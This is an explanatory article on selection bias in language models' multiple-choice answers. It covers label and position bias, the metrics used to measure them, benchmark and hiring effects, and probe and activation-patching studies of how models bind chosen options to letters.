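# Selection bias in question-answering models, and how internal representations are used to reduce it

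## What selection bias in answer choice is

In research on large language models, selection bias is a model's systematic preference for an answer option because of its label or its place in the list, regardless of what the option says. In statistics, the term refers instead to a skewed sample. The bias can appear whenever a model chooses from a fixed set of answers, such as the options in an exam-style benchmark, a shortlist of job applicants, or a pair of chatbot replies.

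A tester asks the question "Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature?" twice. Before the second run, the tester moves the last option to the top and every other option down one place.

| Label | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| A | mercury | zinc |
| B | iron | mercury |
| C | copper | iron |
| D | zinc | copper |

Suppose the model answers "A" both times. Its first answer, mercury, is right, and its second, zinc, is wrong. A model that chose by the content of the options would have answered "A" and then "B". Anyone who tested only the first order would have concluded that the model knew the answer.

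### From the prompt to a letter

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A label such as "A" is usually a single token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. A small model such as Llama-3.2-3B has 28. For each token, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the hidden state, or activation, which each layer updates.

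Two kinds of component do the updating. An attention head compares a query vector at one token with key vectors at other tokens, and copies information from the tokens that match best. Attention is the only route by which anything in the options can reach the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. A feed-forward layer transforms the hidden state at each token separately. After the last layer the model turns the hidden state at the final token into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Writing z for the logits, the probability of token i is

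p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A multiple-choice prompt ends with a cue such as "Answer:", so the next token should be a label. The evaluator compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and records the most probable label as the model's choice. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) calls this the first-token readout. If a company's interface hides the probabilities, the evaluator can use the first token the model writes.

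Under this formula, a small bias can change the model's answer. Suppose the correct option leads its nearest rival by 0.4 logits, but the rival is labeled "A", and the model adds 0.5 logits to "A" regardless of the option's content. The model then chooses the rival. If the correct option led by 3 logits, the same bias would not change the answer, so a bias of constant size causes errors on questions where the model is unsure.

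Evaluators can also have the model write out its answer. *Bits or permutations?*, a 2026 study of small models, cites earlier work finding that when the written answer and the first-token probabilities disagree, the written answer is more robust to reordering the options. Part of the bias may therefore come from the multiple-choice format. A model can give the wrong letter by failing at either of two tasks, since a multiple-choice prompt requires it to find the answer and also to produce the symbol that stands for it (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026, *When Models Decide and When They Bind*).

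### Label bias and position bias

Either of two preferences would explain the pair of "A"s above. Label bias is a preference for an option symbol, such as "A", regardless of its content or position. Position bias is a preference for a place in the list, such as first or last, regardless of the label or content there. In an ordinary list "A" always comes first, so both biases predict the same answers.

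Chauhan (2026), in *PageRecall*, encountered this in a working system that answers questions about research papers. On 50 test questions, the system chose D 22 times, C 12 times, and A and B 8 times each. D was always the last option, so the counts can't show whether the model favored the letter or the position. Chauhan asked each question again with the option texts reordered and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 0.840 to 0.920. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the vote could offset either bias without showing which one was present.

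Telling label bias from position bias requires changing which label appears in which position. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to pick one of four meaningless codes, ZK, MP, RV and QT, and varied the order in which the codes were listed. A version of Cohere's Command model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, regardless of its position, and picked the first item only 10 times. Grok 3 picked the first item in all 50 of its replies, and that item was RV in 11 of them. At least on this task, the Command model has an almost pure label bias and Grok 3 has a pure position bias.

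The 59 model versions in the same study chose unevenly among the labels in 743 of 1,053 test conditions. The share of choices going to the first item differed from one quarter in 477 of 711 conditions and was below one quarter in 211 of those, so models do not consistently favour the first option. Because no option in these tests was better than another, the tests measure bias but not how often it overrides a model's knowledge.

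Another way to separate a preference for certain positions from a preference for certain letters is to give every option the same text and assign the letters to positions at random. *Maya a1* (2026) applies this to a decision model, which returns a probability for each listed option in one forward pass. The model showed both preferences.

### Zheng and colleagues' diagnosis

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to find out which bias matters more. It tested 20 models, from the Llama, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families plus GPT-3.5-turbo, on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA.

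They first rearranged MMLU so that the correct answer always had the same letter. The table below gives accuracy in percent. A model that chose answers by their content would score the same in every column.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 |
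| Falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

The favoured letter differs from model to model, even among models of one family trained on the same data. This counts against the simple explanation that some letter is more often correct in the training text. Within a single model, the preference was fairly stable across benchmarks.

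This test changes an answer's letter and position together, so it cannot identify which one causes the bias. Zheng and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause. To measure bias, they calculated the model's accuracy on the questions whose correct answer had each letter, then took the standard deviation of those accuracies across the letters.

In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. This averages out position bias and leaves label bias. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the spread fell only slightly, from 5.5 points to 5.1. In the other experiment, they removed the labels and had the model choose among the option texts, which leaves only position bias. That spread then fell to 1.0. Across all 20 models, removing the labels cut the spread by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA.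 They concluded that label bias, which they call token bias, was the larger cause, and that position bias was real but irregular.

Some models did not follow the average. Without labels, Llama-30B's spread fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 points, and Llama-2-13B's rose from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because its two biases had been partly cancelling each other. Some of the drop could also come from a change in method. When they removed the labels, Zheng and colleagues had to compare the open models' length-adjusted likelihoods for whole option texts instead of their probabilities for four letters. The shuffling experiment does not have this weakness, and it supports the same conclusion.

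Permanently removing the labels is also a poor remedy, because it lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 points on CommonsenseQA when the prompt contained no worked examples.

### Newer models

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and later evidence suggests that position plays a larger role. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges and showed only the four options, without the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time under Latin letters, 9.8% under Cyrillic letters and 9.0% under digits. If the bias came from the tokens "A" to "D", changing the labels should have shifted it. The labels did affect how often the model chose the last option, which ranged from 31.0% to 47.7%, and Ovcharov describes the bias as "positional first and token-dependent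 second".

However, the Cyrillic А and the digit 1 also come first in their series, so a model that is biased against the first symbol in any series would behave the same way. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem for long lists by numbering the options backwards, so that the first option had the highest number. The open models it tested, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B, still favoured early options. With 160 candidate diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list. It is less certain that this holds for four lettered options, and the model that picked RV 47 times shows that strong label bias still exists. Zheng and colleagues' ranking of the two causes should therefore be treated as a finding about the models they tested.

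The overall effect has shrunk in the largest models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the move-the-answer test on MMLU. When models were asked to answer directly, without worked examples, the gap between the best and worst placement was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2, compared with 13.3 for GPT-3.5-turbo in the table above. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. Li and colleagues kept the letters in alphabetical order, so their gaps combine label bias and position bias.

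### Where it does harm

Selection bias most obviously affects benchmark rankings. In the table above, Llama-30B trails GPT-3.5-turbo by 14 points in the original order but beats it, 68.2 to 65.3, when every correct answer is placed at A. The effect on current leaderboards is subtler. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compares models under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method. Models ranked next to each other tie on the questions that both answer consistently, so their order on the leaderboard comes from questions whose answers change with the set-up. In medicine, *Medmarks* (2026) reports that shuffling the options still shifts the benchmark scores of frontier models, and shifts those of small models more.

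When a model picks a job applicant or a product, there is no answer key as there is in a benchmark, so people may not notice that the order of the list decided the choice. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three models of 2024 choose between résumés and found that order mostly had a stronger effect than the applicant's gender. Order could also override a model's preference, which is more serious than breaking a tie. Yin and colleagues tested for this by raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, and counting choices over many repetitions in both orders. They found that some pairs that had looked like ties were not. In one of them, the model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other, but the order of presentation could override this preference when the randomness was off. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that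 AI shopping agents also show large position effects, which differ from model to model.

Models that judge other models' answers also show this bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge.

### Why look inside the model

The simplest remedies adjust the model's output. One is to ask the question with the options in several orders and average the probabilities that each option text receives. With n options, putting every text beside every label once takes n passes through the model, and trying every order takes n! passes. For four options, that means 4 or 24 passes, and for ten, 10 or more than 3.6 million. Sampling a few orders takes fewer passes than trying them all, but still adds computation. Lin and colleagues' version, on lists of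 160 options, raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 57.5% to 76.5% and needed 5.76 model calls per question on average. Another remedy, prior correction, takes less computation. It divides each label's probability by an estimate of how much the model favours that label in general. PriDe, a method of this kind by Zheng and colleagues, makes the estimate from a small sample of questions.

Such a correction uses only the final probabilities. Suppose a model gives "A" 50% and "B" 30% on two questions. Its processing of the answers' content favoured "A" on the first question and "B" on the second, where a bias towards the letter "A" then changed the output. Because the probabilities are identical, dividing both sets by the same estimate gives the same result for both questions.

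Hidden states may help show whether selection bias affects which content the model chooses or the letter it then outputs. Wong and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from hidden states, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Just after the last option, the probes could read the list position of the content the model had chosen. They could read the letter only later, close to the point where the model answers. If bias enters between those two points, the unbiased choice is still present in the hidden states when the model outputs the wrong letter. Someone with access to those states could read the choice directly or remove the distortion, possibly in a single pass. This access requires the model's weights, which the developers of most leading commercial models do not release. Being able to read the chosen position also doesn't prove that the bias enters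 late, because a preference for early options could already have influenced which content the model chose.

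## How selection bias is measured and how large it is

The figures so far come from different measures of selection bias, and those measures can give conflicting results. For example, a model may change its answers often without favouring any letter, or favour one letter strongly but only on a few questions.

### Statistics that need an answer key

Zheng and colleagues' measure is called the standard deviation of recalls (RStd), where a letter's recall is the model's accuracy on the questions with that correct letter. For K letters with recalls r_1 to r_K and mean recall r̄,

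RStd = √[ (1/K) Σ_i (r_i − r̄)² ].

Recalls of 70%, 60%, 60% and 50% give an RStd of 7.1 points. Some researchers divide RStd by the mean recall, r̄, to get the relative standard deviation (RSD), so that the same spread gives a higher value for a less accurate model.

When a benchmark keeps its original order, the questions whose answer is at A differ from those whose answer is at B. If one group is harder, RStd rises even if the model is unbiased. Chance also raises RStd. With 100 questions per letter, an unbiased model that is right half the time would typically show an RStd of about 4 points.

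Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, compare totals instead. Their Choice Kullback-Leibler Divergence (CKLD), which they devised to evaluate a pruning method, uses the share p_i of questions whose correct answer has letter i and the share q_i of the model's answers that have that letter:

CKLD = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i).

CKLD is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they move apart. If the correct answers fall evenly on four letters and a model answers "A" 40% of the time and each other letter 20%, CKLD is about 0.05 with natural logarithms. If it answers "A" 70% of the time and each other letter 10%, CKLD is about 0.43. A low CKLD does not guarantee good answers, because a model that picks letters at random also has a CKLD close to zero.

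Both statistics depend heavily on how the evaluator reads the model's answer, so a bias figure means little unless the researchers also report that method. When Choi and colleagues read Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers on ARC-Challenge from its letter probabilities, accuracy was 52.3% and CKLD was 0.494. When they let the model write a reply and matched the text to the most similar option, accuracy rose to 65.7% and CKLD fell to 0.007. For Bloomz-7b1, an older model, the same change lowered CKLD from 0.283 to 0.208 but raised RSD from 0.461 to 0.703.

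### Statistics that compare orderings

RStd and CKLD, as researchers usually compute them, use each question once, so they can't show whether the model would have answered that question differently in another order. The flip rate can. The evaluator asks each question in all K cyclic orderings and counts the questions on which the chosen content changes:

FL = (number of questions whose chosen content changes) / (number of questions).

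Ok and colleagues give an example in which Phi-3-mini was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the four options rotated through every position. The model answered "A" each time, choosing heat, electrical, solar and light in turn. The correct answer is heat, so a test that used only the original order would have marked the model correct. In the other three orders, heat received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the option at A received the rest. The model had some information about the correct answer, but its bias toward A outweighed it.

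The flip rate depends on how many orderings the evaluator tries. Ok and colleagues ran a subset of models and benchmarks in all 24 orders of four options. On average, 38% of questions flipped under the four rotations and 47% under all 24 orders. The models ranked almost identically under both, so the rotations are adequate for comparing models but understate how many answers depend on order.

A model's confidence can also shift without changing its answer. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, capture this with the Permutation Bias Metric (PBM). For one question with n options, it is the variance of each option's probability across all n! orderings, averaged over the options:

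PBM = (1/n) Σ_i Var_π[ P(o_i | question, ordering π) ],

where o_i is the content of option i. The benchmark score is the average over questions. Suppose that, of two options, the better one receives a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Its mean is 0.75 and its variance 0.0225, and the other option has the same variance, so PBM is 0.0225 even though the answer never flips. PBM needs no answer key, and because it changes smoothly with the probabilities, researchers can train a model to reduce it. It does require access to those probabilities, and a model that is equally unsure about every option in every order gets a perfect score.

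An evaluator who does have an answer key can ask how bad accuracy gets under the least favourable order. Let A_j be the accuracy when every correct answer is at letter j, SC the share of questions that the model gets right in every rotation, and h_j its accuracy on the flipping questions when their correct answer is at j. Then

A_j = SC + FL × h_j.

The lowest A_j is the worst-case accuracy for a single placement. SC is stricter because it counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation. The placement range is the difference between the highest and lowest A_j, the kind of gap measured in the answer-moving tests. Computing RStd from these accuracies also removes the problem of unequal questions, because each question's correct answer appears once at every letter.

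### One score, two behaviours

A further statistic, the pooled selection-rate standard deviation, or pooled SD, needs only the chosen letters. If f(r) is the share of all answers, over every question and ordering, that fall on letter r, then

pooled SD = √[ (1/K) Σ_r (f(r) − 1/K)² ].

Ok and colleagues proved that the pooled SD equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew when every option appears equally often at every position. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to the flipping questions are distributed across the option letters.

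To see why, take a question on which the model always chooses the same content. Over the K rotations, that content appears once beside each letter, so the question adds the same number of answers to every letter. Only flipping questions can make the totals uneven. If g(r) is the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r, then

f(r) = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × g(r).

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

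f(r) − 1/K = FL × (g(r) − 1/K).

Each letter's departure from an even share is FL times its departure among the flipping questions. The standard deviation therefore shrinks by the same factor:

std(f) = FL × std(g).

The following example has two invented models, each answering 100 four-option questions in four rotations, for 400 answers in total.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
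| Shares of A/B/C/D among flipping questions' answers | 0.40/0.20/0.20/0.20 | 0.85/0.05/0.05/0.05 |
| Positional skew | 0.0866 | 0.3464 |
| Flipping questions' answers at A/B/C/D | 64/32/32/32 | 34/2/2/2 |
| Stable questions' answers at each letter | 60 | 90 |
| All answers at A/B/C/D | 124/92/92/92 | 124/92/92/92 |
| Pooled SD | 0.0346 | 0.0346 |

The two models have identical final totals, so no statistic that uses only those totals can distinguish them. The placement range may also be the same. If the correct answer to a flipping question is equally likely to be any of its options, moving every correct answer from B to A should raise both models' accuracy by 8 points. But reordering the options can change 40 of Model X's answers and only 10 of Model Y's. Anyone relying on individual answers would prefer Y, although Y has the stronger preference for a letter. Y's skew is close to 0.433,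 the maximum for four options, which a model reaches when all its flipping answers fall on one letter.

The same thing happens with real models. Ok and colleagues found nearly equal pooled SDs in two cases with opposite combinations of the two factors: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logical reading. They also compared base models with versions trained further after pretraining. In about one in six of the comparisons where both changes were statistically clear, the pooled SD and the flip rate moved in opposite directions. A developer who looked only at the pooled SD would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the extra training made those models more or less sensitive to order.

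The identity fails if some options appear more often in certain positions. With four randomly chosen orders, the pooled SD typically differed from the product by about a sixth. When the options are rotated, the positional skew also combines label bias and position bias. Because the identity is arithmetic, explaining why a model flips its answer requires evidence from models.

### When answers flip, and where they go

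Ok and colleagues measured flip rate and positional skew in 41 open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. Across the model–benchmark pairs, the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.95 for flip rate but only −0.33 for positional skew. More accurate models flip less, but they don't necessarily spread their remaining flips more evenly.

Some of the first correlation is unavoidable. A question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K orderings, so the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − accuracy). At 90% accuracy with four options, for example, at most 40% of questions can flip. This limit was enough to account for the whole correlation on the two-option benchmarks, but not on the four-option ones. Where four-option accuracy was 75% or lower, the limit had no effect, and the correlation was still −0.88.

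Flipping seems to be linked to uncertainty. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. Given one flipping and one stable question, the flipping one had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The pattern was weaker, at 76%, among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so it doesn't just reflect hard questions flipping more often. A letter preference of constant size would produce this pattern. However, Ok and colleagues found only a correlation and did not test whether uncertainty causes the flips.

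The positional skew seems to measure a model's preference for certain letters. Ok and colleagues tested this by estimating each model's label prior, which is how much it favours each letter in general, from 5% of the questions and measuring the skew on the rest. Models with more uneven priors had larger skews. After allowing for accuracy, the rank correlation was 0.50 or 0.73, depending on the method used to estimate the prior. The answers that flipped also leaned towards the letters that the prior favoured. On four-option benchmarks, the typical cosine similarity between this lean and the prior was 0.87, where 1 means the same direction, and shuffling the prior's letters reduced it to −0.10. Accordingly, correcting for the prior mainly reduces the skew and barely changes the flip rate.

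Neither factor measures whether the answers are right. If a model is asked which metal is liquid at room temperature and picks iron in every rotation, its answer is wrong but doesn't flip. The question adds nothing to the pooled SD, and if the model is confident, it adds almost nothing to PBM. Methods that combine orderings can also create consistent wrong answers. When Ok and colleagues multiplied each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong option. A lower flip rate is an improvement only if accuracy, or preferably SC, also rises.

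### How biased current models are

The bias is still large among open models. Ok and colleagues report an average placement range of 16.7 points on benchmarks with at least four options. When they compared pairs of models on the same benchmark, 15.4% of the pairs changed rank in at least one rotation. The newest models in their set belong to the Qwen3 family, so these figures describe small and somewhat older models better than the current leading ones.

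Li and colleagues cover a wider range, and their results show how much the prompt matters. The table gives the gap in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the correct answer, with the models' thinking modes off.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, 5 worked examples | Step by step | Step by step, 5 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
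| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

In Li and colleagues' results, the smallest model is much more biased than the others. Averaged over the four prompts, Qwen3-1.7B has a gap of 20.7 points, while every model with at least 8 billion parameters has a gap between 3.8 and 8.2, with no steady decline as size increases. Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when it answers directly. The paper's conclusion that scale greatly reduces the bias is broader than these figures support.

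Worked examples in the prompt can increase selection bias. They raised the gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. This may be because the correct answers in the examples are spread unevenly across the answer letters, so the model learns from the prompt to prefer some letters.

A model can have low bias in English and much higher bias in other languages. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4 was the exception, with a gap of at most 3.4 points in any of the five languages.

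Closed models add another complication because they may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Ok and colleagues therefore asked three newer OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions in four rotations, then repeated the first rotation. The last two columns below show how often two replies disagreed.

| Model | Flip rate | Positional skew | Same order twice | Two different orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
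| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 0.019 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 0.026 | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 34.2% | 0.011 | 16.8% | 21.0% |

A third of gpt-6-luna's answers changed when the options were reordered, but the repeated run shows that most of this instability is randomness. Reordering added about 4 points to the model's rate of disagreement and made no clear difference for the other two models. A statistical test found no letter preference in any of the three. The strongest evidence on recent closed models therefore shows little or no selection bias on four-option exam questions in English, although it comes from one benchmark and one company.

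These models may still have a preference. If flips occur mainly when the options are close, a model that knows most of the answers will rarely show one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a clear bias against the first option in Ovcharov's test, which hid the question. A low bias score on MMLU may reflect how easy the questions have become more than how the model would choose between two equally good job applicants.

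### Whether reasoning removes the bias

Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for most of the models that Li and colleagues tested. They then switched on the thinking modes of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Thinking made V3.2's accuracy more even across the four placements. V4's accuracy was already nearly even, and thinking lowered it. The conclusion that thinking models are "almost immune" to position bias therefore rests mainly on V3.2.

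*More Thinking, More Bias*, a paper from May 2026, ties position bias to longer reasoning, but this link doesn't show that turning thinking on makes a model more biased. Thinking could reduce a model's bias overall even if its longest chains of reasoning went with its most biased answers. This would happen if hard questions led to long reasoning and also left the model undecided, so that the order of the options settled the choice.

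Longer reasoning can be a sign that a question is difficult. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' solutions to mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among solutions of moderate length and fell to 44.4% in the longest group. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, it fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was almost the same at all lengths. If difficulty explains the link between length and bias, the link should be weaker in models like Qwen3-30B-Thinking. If longer reasoning itself causes bias, a model should become more biased when it reasons longer about the same question.

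Some of the disagreement may also come from the statistics used. Li and colleagues' gap compares average accuracies, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. A thinking model could have a gap near zero and still change many of its answers when the options change position, as gpt-6-luna does without favouring a letter. Analysing individual answers would detect these changes.

Results conflict more directly on ordinary step-by-step prompting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four small models make choices that reveal their attitude to risk, with and without writing an explanation first. When the models explained first, the estimated position bias, where zero means none, rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3-8B, it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. Li and colleagues,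 who also tested Qwen3-8B, found that step-by-step prompting reduced its gap on MMLU from 6.6 to 5.0 points.

The results probably differ because the studies used different tasks. On an MMLU question, a model that reasons its way to the correct answer is less influenced by the order of the options. A choice between a safe and a risky option has no correct answer, so the model may just write a justification for the option it already favoured because of its position. If so, the studies are consistent, but the good results for thinking models apply to questions with a checkable answer and may not extend to choices between applicants or products.

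### Longer lists

Exam benchmarks rarely have more than ten options, but a model that assigns medical codes or selects a software tool may have to choose from hundreds. Lin and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 5 to 160 and, in one test, to 640. On HotpotQA, where the model had to find the relevant passage for a question, going from 5 to 160 candidates lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini. When the task was to choose a diagnosis, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98.5% with 5 candidates to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. None of the three open models exceeded about 9% with 640 candidates.

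Selection bias shows in how a model's choices are distributed across positions. A fall in accuracy on longer lists is not enough to show it, because every extra candidate is another chance to be wrong. With 160 diagnoses and correct answers spread evenly through the list, an unbiased model would make about 20% of its choices from each fifth. Qwen3-30B made 46% of its choices from the first fifth and 9% from the last, and Phi-4-mini made 69% and 3%. A model that handles short lists well can still strongly prefer early options in a long one.

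Longer prompts don't seem to be the main reason accuracy falls when candidates are added. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the diagnosis task by at most 8.5 points and slightly raised it on HotpotQA. Adding candidates lowered accuracy much more. The irrelevant-text control is incomplete because it doesn't reach the length of a HotpotQA prompt with 160 passages, which is about 14,400 tokens.

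Lin and colleagues also found the strongest wrong passage in each list of 80 and inserted the correct passage at different positions. The later the correct passage came, the more often Llama-3.1-8B stayed with the wrong one. Step-by-step reasoning raised the model's accuracy on long lists but barely weakened its preference for early candidates.

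## How a model picks an option internally

A flip rate shows that a model's answer depends on the order of the options, but it doesn't show where in the computation this dependence arises. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) used the term "multiple choice symbol binding" for the ability to match an answer to its letter, and found that this ability varies greatly between models.

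A model can sometimes identify the right answer by its text but not by its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter version got 26% when scored by letter, about what guessing would give, and 32% when scored by the text of the answers. The 70-billion-parameter version got 68% by letter and 65% by text.

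Wong and colleagues found that their probes could read the chosen option's position before its letter. They conclude that the model first selects an option and later binds it to a letter. They tested the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the 36-layer Qwen3-8B on two sets of questions. The first had 100 prompts that stated an object's colour and then asked for it, so the model only had to match the colour to an option and give its letter. The second was ARC-Easy, with 2,365 four-option school science questions.

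### Signs of a decision during reading

Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state can contain information only about those tokens. Researchers can therefore check what the model has computed by each point in the prompt.

Wong and colleagues began with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At the label tokens, the hidden states formed a separate cluster for each position, and the first component mainly separated the first option from the rest. When they shuffled the labels, the pattern in Llama still mostly followed the order of the list. In Qwen3-8B the pattern changed substantially, so a direction that seems to encode position in that model may partly encode the letter.

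Each cluster also split by whether the previous option was correct. The first option may look different because no option precedes it. At the line break after an option, the hidden states split by whether that option was correct. In the colour task, this could simply reflect a repeated word, since the correct colour also appears in the question. On ARC-Easy, the split was fainter and appeared only in some layers.

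Linear probes gave clearer results. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on ARC-Easy to predict, from the hidden state at the line break after each option, whether that option was correct. For each held-out question, they took the highest-scoring option as the probe's prediction. Accuracy was poor in early layers, rose through the middle ones and stayed high to the end. When they applied the same probe to the colour prompts without retraining it, it identified the right option every time in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen3-8B. A probe that had only learned facts about school science could not have done this, so the models seem to score options in a similar way on both tasks.

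The paper describes this probe inconsistently, sometimes as predicting the correct option and sometimes as predicting the option the model goes on to choose. These are the same when the model is right, but they differ on questions where selection bias causes an error.

### Separating the winning place from the winning letter

Wong and colleagues trained a second probe to identify the winning option among all four. They trained it at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of the cue "Answer: (". The probe could identify the winning option in the intermediate layers at the line break, but at the cue it did poorly until the late layers, where its accuracy rose sharply.

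In an ordinary list, the option labeled "B" is also the second option, so this result doesn't show whether the probe had learned to detect the letter or the position. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the labels and leaving the contents in place. Suppose the list reads zinc, mercury, iron, copper, and the labels from top to bottom are now C, A, D, B. Mercury is still second, but its letter is A. For mercury, a probe that detects position will still output the second option, while one that detects letters will output "A". They scored the output of the unchanged probes against both position and letter.

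| Where the probe reads | Scored by the winner's place | Scored by the winner's new letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Accurate in middle layers | Fails in every layer |
| Cue just before the answer | Fails in late layers | Rises late to nearly perfect |

This is the strongest evidence for the two stages. The signal that the probe found after the list follows the content's position, and the signal just before the answer follows the letter. However, the model could also represent the letter at the earlier point. Position and letter always matched in the probe's training data, so the probe could have used whichever was easier to read and ignored the other. Training a new probe on shuffled lists would test this.

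### What patching adds to the probes

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Activation patching tests for use by copying hidden states between runs. The researcher runs the model on an original prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on an altered prompt with a different correct letter. During the second run, the researcher replaces one hidden state, or part of one, with the saved version. If the answer moves towards the original letter, the copied part influences the answer. Wong and colleagues measured the effect as

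faithfulness = (z_patched − z_altered) / (z_original − z_altered),

where each z is the logit of the original prompt's correct letter in that run. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original logit.

They altered prompts in two ways, by swapping the labels of the correct option and another option, or by swapping their contents. At the line breaks after those options, they first copied only the component along the correctness probe's direction w:

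h_new = h_altered + (w·h_original − w·h_altered) w.

They could copy from an option to the option in the altered prompt with either the same content or the same label. The table gives the faithfulness of each patch, with the result of copying the whole hidden state in brackets.

| Model and alteration | Matched by content | Matched by label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, labels swapped | −0.01 (1.02) | 0.87 (0.94) |
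| Llama-3.2-3B, contents swapped | −0.28 (0.70) | 0.75 (0.18) |
| Qwen3-8B, labels swapped | 0.05 (0.76) | 0.45 (0.72) |
| Qwen3-8B, contents swapped | 0.00 (0.71) | 0.38 (0.91) |

Wong and colleagues suggest that the correctness direction is tied to the label, because patching along it works only when they match options by label. The result also fits a simpler explanation, in which the direction holds a score for the option's content and the model uses that score. If mercury is correct in both prompts, copying its correctness score onto mercury again should change nothing. Matching by label gives a high score to an option that is wrong in the altered prompt, and the model then tends to choose that option's letter.

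Swapping only the labels left each option's content and position unchanged. Copying an option's whole hidden state from the original prompt onto the same option in the swapped prompt restored the original letter, fully in Llama and mostly in Qwen. The copied state must therefore have carried information about the letter. The model seems to store a letter with each option as it reads the list, and the later stage retrieves the chosen option's letter.

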